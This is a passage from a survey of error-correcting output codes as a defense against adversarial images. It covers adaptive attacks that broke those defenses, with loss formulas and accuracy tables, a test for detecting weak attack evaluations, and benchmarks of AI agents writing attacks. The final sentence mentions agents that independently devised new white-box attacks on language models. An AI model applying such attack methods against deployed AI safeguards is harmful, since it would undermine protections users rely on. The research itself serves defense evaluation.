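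*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* classifies the attack under two of its six recurring themes. One is to attack the full defense, or a function close to it, and this attack used a single loss that covered all the networks and the comparison with the codewords. The other is to identify the important parts of a defense and target them. In this defense, those parts were the networks and codewords, which determine the class, while the extra logarithms only got in the way of the gradient.

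Another of the thirteen defenses assigned each image to the nearest of ten fixed target vectors, much as an output code picks the nearest codeword, and it had a similar weakness. The standard attack, which applied softmax and cross-entropy to the distances, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which works against defensive distillation, reduced it only to 18%. Moving the network's output directly toward the target vector of each wrong class reduced it to under 0.5%.

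Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for the thirteen attacks, and they concluded that the problem with evaluations was methodological. But no single attack would have broken all the defenses, so they argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Before submitting the paper, they offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of every defense. One group did not reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

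### A targeted attack on the output bits

Tramèr and colleagues had counted any wrong answer as a success. Zhang and colleagues set themselves a harder task by picking one wrong class at random for each image and counting only that class. They also trained their own models, based on a standard image network called VGG-16. All the bits shared the first six layers, and each then had its own branch of ten layers. They used 16-bit Hadamard codes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a 32-bit code for 32 classes of German traffic signs.

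They first adjusted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the defense. The original attack compares the logits of different classes, but in an output code a logit belongs to a bit and not to a class. The adjusted version compares the correlations between the squashed outputs and the codewords. Zhang and colleagues expected these correlations to respond less to changes in the image than the logits do, so they also designed an attack on the logits themselves. It looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

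‖δ‖₂ − λ · min( minᵢ 2tᵢzᵢ , c )

Here tᵢ is bit *i* of the target class's codeword, either +1 or −1, and zᵢ is the matching logit. The product tᵢzᵢ is positive when the logit already has the sign the attacker wants. The constant λ balances the size of the perturbation against the success of the attack, and *c* sets how confident the wrong answer should be.

The inner minimum selects the bit furthest from its target. If three target bits are +1, −1 and +1 and the logits are 4, 3 and −1, the products are 4, −3 and −1. The attack therefore works on the second bit until its product rises above −1, and then on the third. Unlike in the stand-in function above, one very large logit cannot make up for several wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach after noticing that they could change one output bit while leaving the others almost unchanged. This independence, which Verma and Swami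 had wanted so that errors would be less likely to occur together, let an attacker change the bits one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 images from each dataset. The table gives the success rates at their strongest settings, with the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel in brackets. These changes are on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, converted from the decibel figures they reported.

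| Dataset | New attack, output code | Adjusted Carlini-Wagner, output code | Carlini-Wagner, one-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% (3.1) | 92.6% (3.6) | 100% (2.6) |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% (2.9) | 42.3% (2.8) | 81.5% (1.9) |
| MNIST | 72.3% (19.5) | 57.6% (24.5) | 78% (13.9) |

The choice of attack mattered most on traffic signs, which had the longest codewords. Tested only with the adjusted Carlini-Wagner attack, the output code would have seemed to resist most attacks on that dataset. A third attack, which moves the logits toward those of real images from the target class, also succeeded only 42% of the time on traffic signs. It did about as well as the new attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST.

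The lower success rate on MNIST is weak evidence that the code helped, since the one-hot network was nearly as hard to attack. The new attack's success rate on MNIST rose from 29.3% at the weakest setting to 72.3% at the strongest, with no sign of leveling off, so stronger settings could have raised it further.

Fooling the output-code networks required larger changes than fooling the one-hot networks, by about 20% on CIFAR-10, 40% on MNIST and 50% on traffic signs. Some of this difference may be due to the different attacks, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the code brings a minor gain in security. Their results do not give a robust accuracy at ε = 0.031, because their attacks kept the overall perturbation small without limiting the change to any single pixel.

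They also tested the claim that adversarial examples can be detected by their low confidence. On CIFAR-10, their network gave the correct class of clean images an average probability of 0.908. With *c* = 0, the attack stops as soon as each bit has the right sign, and the wrong class received an average probability of 0.546. A user could have flagged many of those images. With *c* = 5, every logit must be at least 2.5 in the target's direction. Each tanh output then matches its target bit to within 0.014, and the wrong class scores at least 15.8 out of 16. Its average probability rose to 0.993, higher than that of the correct class on clean images.

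Raising the confidence target made the attack only a little harder. The typical change per pixel grew from 3.0 to 4.3 brightness steps, and the success rate fell from 88.0% to 82.7%, partly because Zhang and colleagues now counted only images that met the higher target as successes. With that target, they found that no threshold on the predicted class's probability could separate adversarial images from clean ones.

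## Later output codes and better tests of evaluations, 2021 to 2026

The attacks of 2020 broke particular networks, so an output code might still have given a better design some robustness. Philippon and Gagné found such a design in 2023. Their best ensemble classified about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images correctly under adaptive attacks, but only when every bit had its own network. Other researchers reported higher accuracy, but they used weaker attacks. In the same period, researchers developed a test for detecting weak attacks and began to measure whether AI agents could write strong ones.

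### A jointly trained network

In the 2021 version of *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, Song, Kang and Tay trained all the binary classifiers together and chose a code with well-separated columns. They measured the distance between two columns by the variation of information (VI):

VI(a, b) = H(a) + H(b) − 2 · I(a, b)

Each column splits the classes into two groups. H is the entropy of a split, which is 1 bit when the groups are equal in size, and I is the information that the two splits share. The table compares a column that puts five of ten classes on each side with four others:

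| Other column | Hamming distance | VI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| Exact opposite | 10 | 0 |
| One class on the other side | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two classes from each side exchanged | 4 | 1.94 |

Hamming distance rates the opposite column as the most different, although it defines the same task. VI gives it a distance of zero.

To test whether this mattered, Song and colleagues built a 30-bit code whose last 15 columns were the opposites of the first 15. The codewords were still far apart, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell only from 85.1% to 84.0%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 31.1%.

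Their network shares even more layers than the 2019 ensemble. It is based on ResNet20, a standard image network with nine main blocks. All 30 bits share the first eight blocks and the final layer, and each has its own copy of the ninth block. A term in the training loss was meant to make each classifier's features uninformative to the others. Because the bits share a final layer, this term reduces to a reward for uncertain outputs. Song and colleagues recognized this as label smoothing (training on labels moved slightly away from 0 and 1). Removing the term from a 10-bit network lowered accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%, but the drop may come from the change in confidence rather than a loss of diversity.

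The 71.6% figure is for a perturbation limit of 0.04, larger than the usual 0.031. Song and colleagues knew about the 2020 attacks, so they removed the unstable logarithm and used a margin loss. Even so, their own results show that the attack was weak. It left the 16-bit ensemble from 2019 with 63.1% accuracy, while Verma and Swami had measured 51.5% at the smaller limit. In a separate experiment, a different PGD attack at ε = 0.03 lowered the new 30-bit network's accuracy to 59.6%. Any adversarial example within 0.03 is also within 0.04, so the network's robust accuracy at 0.04 cannot be above 59.6%.

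Accuracy under PGD also varied oddly with code length. It was 49.9% with 15 bits, 50.2% with 20 and 48.5% with 25, then jumped to 71.6% with 30. Longer codes should improve error correction more gradually.

Song and colleagues also attacked the logits directly, on a slightly different version of the network, but accuracy was even higher, at 79.1%. They suspected that they had not tuned the attack well and left stronger attacks to future work. Philippon and Gagné later tested Song and colleagues' adversarial training method, but not their network.

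### Independent classifiers

Philippon and Gagné gave each bit its own network of eleven convolutional layers. They compared this with versions in which two or four bits share the first nine layers. The 16-bit version with four bits per group closely resembles the 2019 ensemble.

They ran PGD for 200 steps at ε = 0.031, with cross-entropy or the margin loss, and with or without tanh. In some runs they kept the last successful adversarial example instead of the image from the final step. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under whichever version of PGD worked best:

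| Code length | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 bits | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

The accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of 16 networks, each trained to recognize all ten classes, fell to almost zero, so having many separate networks is not enough. The 64-bit code with four bits per group also has 16 separate sets of shared layers, but its accuracy was only 5.6%. Robustness seems to depend on how few bits rely on the same features.

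However, some of the difference between the coded networks and the ordinary ensembles could come from the training rather than the code. Philippon and Gagné trained the coded networks for 1,000 passes through the data with a hinge loss on each bit, and the ordinary networks for 400 passes with cross-entropy.

The number of wrong bits is further evidence that errors are less likely to coincide in separate networks. In the 16-bit code, four wrong bits can be enough to change the answer. Attacks on classifiers that shared layers most often produced eight wrong bits, enough to reach another class's codeword. Attacks on independent classifiers more often produced close to four.

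Song and colleagues had found that sharing layers had the opposite effect. Their network was 71.6% accurate under PGD with shared layers and 51.1% accurate without them. They attributed the lower accuracy to overfitting in the larger, unshared network, which was also less accurate on clean images, at 79.2%. Philippon and Gagné's result deserves more weight because their attacks were stronger, although the two groups also used different networks and training methods.

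#### Code length and the choice of attack

Whether longer codes seem to help depends on the attack. These are the results for independent classifiers when the attack keeps its last success:

| Attack loss | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Margin loss | 26.6% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

If the evaluation had used cross-entropy alone, the 64-bit code would have looked the most robust. Verma and Swami had seen a similar pattern in 2019, when longer codes raised accuracy much more under PGD than under DAA.

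Philippon and Gagné attributed the lack of improvement to the code's columns. Any two columns in their 16-bit code differed on at least three classes, but some pairs in the 64-bit code differed on only one, so some classifiers learned nearly the same task. They did not test this explanation by changing the columns while keeping the length fixed. Song and colleagues had made this comparison with their code of opposite columns, but they used a weaker attack.

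Keeping the last successful adversarial example found during the attack changed accuracy much more than removing tanh. For the independent 16-bit ensemble, it lowered accuracy under ordinary PGD from 41.1% to 26.4%. Removing tanh as well raised accuracy slightly, to 27.7%. The attack moved each pixel by a third of the perturbation limit at every step, so it could easily find an adversarial example and then move past it.

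The training loss may explain why tanh did little harm here. The hinge loss on each bit is max(1 − *az*, 0), where *a* is the correct bit, +1 or −1, and *z* is the logit. The loss is zero once *az* reaches 1, so it does not push logits towards 10, where the slope of tanh rounds to zero.

#### How firm the 26.4% is

The 26.4% accuracy is an upper bound, and a stronger attack would probably lower it. Philippon and Gagné used untargeted attacks, while Tramèr and colleagues had attacked toward each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Philippon and Gagné also reported each attack separately. Counting an image as misclassified whenever any attack succeeded would have given the same or lower accuracy.

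They attacked 2,000 randomly selected images, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. The small differences between code lengths are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 1.4% and 26.4% is too large to be sampling error. To check for gradient masking, they raised the perturbation limit, and accuracy fell to about zero at ε = 0.08.

The benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. At ε = 0.06, the independent 16-bit ensemble kept 29.0% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary ensemble of 16 networks. Philippon and Gagné suggested that more complex images let the classifiers learn more varied features, but left the question open.

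### Adversarial training for each bit

Song and colleagues had combined their code with adversarial training by attacking the whole ensemble and training every classifier on the resulting images. Philippon and Gagné objected that an attack on a 16-bit ensemble may succeed by fooling only four classifiers, so the other twelve train on images that do not fool them. They instead ran a separate PGD attack on each classifier and trained that classifier on the resulting images.

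| Images made by attacking | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each classifier | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Each classifier | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| Whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| Whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| Whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |

Separate attacks gave better results in the test, and more training steps did not close the gap. But the gain over plain adversarial training is doubtful. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no output code, kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD and had higher clean accuracy. Their attack was shorter and their network was much larger, so the comparison is rough. A fair test would train an ordinary network of the same size as the ensemble and attack both in the same way, but Philippon and Gagné did not include one.

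### Codes learned from data

Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, let the network learn its own codewords. They first used contrastive learning to train it to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image. They then averaged the codes of each class's images to get that class's codeword. Other loss terms pushed codewords apart and made columns less similar.

They tested three versions. In the first, the codewords stay fixed after the initial training, and in the second they keep changing as the network learns to classify. The third takes the finished codewords from the second and trains a new network on them. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as a one-step attack:

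| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Contrastive learning, no code | 90.1% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| Codewords fixed early | 90.1% | 39.8% | 2.4% |
| Codewords updated during training | 90.3% | 40.8% | 3.2% |
| New network, finished codewords | 84.3% | 21.9% | 14.5% |

The highest figure is well below Philippon and Gagné's 26.4%, but the two are not directly comparable because Chou and Chen did not state the perturbation limit. On traffic signs, the third version kept 13.0% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

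Chou and Chen concluded that learned codes outperform hand-designed and random ones, but they reported no results for networks with hand-designed or random codes. They also used only the two standard attacks. Without an adaptive attack, even the 14.5% could be partly due to gradient masking. They cited Verma and Swami's defense as a method for improving robustness but did not cite the 2020 paper that broke it. They did cite Philippon and Gagné, who describe the break and its cause.

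### A test with a planted adversarial example

The usual way to expose a weak attack is to find a stronger one, which can take an expert a lot of work. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a quicker check. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the original attack finds one. For most defenses, the procedure for each test image is as follows:

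1. Make 999 random variations of the image inside the perturbation limit, and one more in which every pixel changes by the full ε.
2. Run all of these through the network and record the features that reach its final layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new one that separates the features of the single extreme variation from all the others. If no layer can do this perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the defense's original attack on the modified network.

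The extreme variation is within the limit and receives a different label from the original image, so it is an adversarial example for the new network. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds this or another adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

The modified network keeps most of the defense, including anything in the earlier layers that might hinder an attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also scaled the new layer to give its logits the same range as the original ones, since very large or small logits can make an attack fail. To check that the task was not too easy, they compared the attack with random guessing inside the perturbation limit.

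Verma and Swami's defense has no single final layer, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained an ensemble of new binary output layers instead. The 2019 evaluation failed the test, and the improved attack passed it. Unlike the curve of accuracy against perturbation limit, this test works directly at the limit for which a defense claims robustness, so Verma and Swami could have run it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

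Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Stronger attacks can break all thirteen defenses. One of the failed evaluations was for a 2021 defense that nobody had yet broken, and the attack in that evaluation scored only 0.04 on the test. They found that the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and lowered the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

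The test missed the flaws in two evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but its users had aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. For images the network already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

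Passing the test therefore does not prove that an attack is strong enough. The planted adversarial example may also be easier to find than adversarial examples against the original defense. Designers of unusual defenses may need to build their own version of the test.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no fixed procedure works against every defense. An AI agent (a language model that can run code and choose its next step from the results) is not limited to a fixed procedure. It can read a defense's code and write an attack tailored to that defense.

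*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break defenses against adversarial examples. It includes 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers, including Verma and Swami's. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation limit. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

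The researchers split the work into four tasks: running the model, making it differentiable, carrying out a one-step attack and extending the attack to many steps. In the results from March 2025, the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses running and made 22 differentiable, but broke only 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent sometimes followed a useless gradient and never found the correct fix.

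No agent broke Verma and Swami's defense. The best attack, written by GPT-4o, lowered its accuracy from 89.0% on clean inputs to 62.9%. Verma and Swami had themselves reported a lower accuracy under attack, 57.4%, and human experts had reduced it to under 5% in 2020. The agents might have seen the 2020 paper in training, but across the benchmark, giving a model the paper that had broken a defense did not significantly improve its success rate.

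These attacks could not distinguish broken defenses from sound ones. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, adversarial training and its variants were the only defenses of this kind that had withstood stronger attacks. But the best agent attacks reduced the accuracy of three networks trained with later variants, TRADES, AWP and MART, to 57.2%, 61.1% and 61.6%. By these figures alone, the 2019 defense would seem more robust than all three.

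Agents improved quickly. In the July 2025 version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defenses, and that several agents together broke 37%. The agents together broke 87% of another 24 defenses, which researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working with messy research code.

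These results show that agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks unaided, which contradicts a strict reading of the 2020 claim. In mid-2025, however, agents could not yet replace a human expert on most defenses. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 37% is probably lower than what agents could achieve now. In a related area, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that, without human help, developed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
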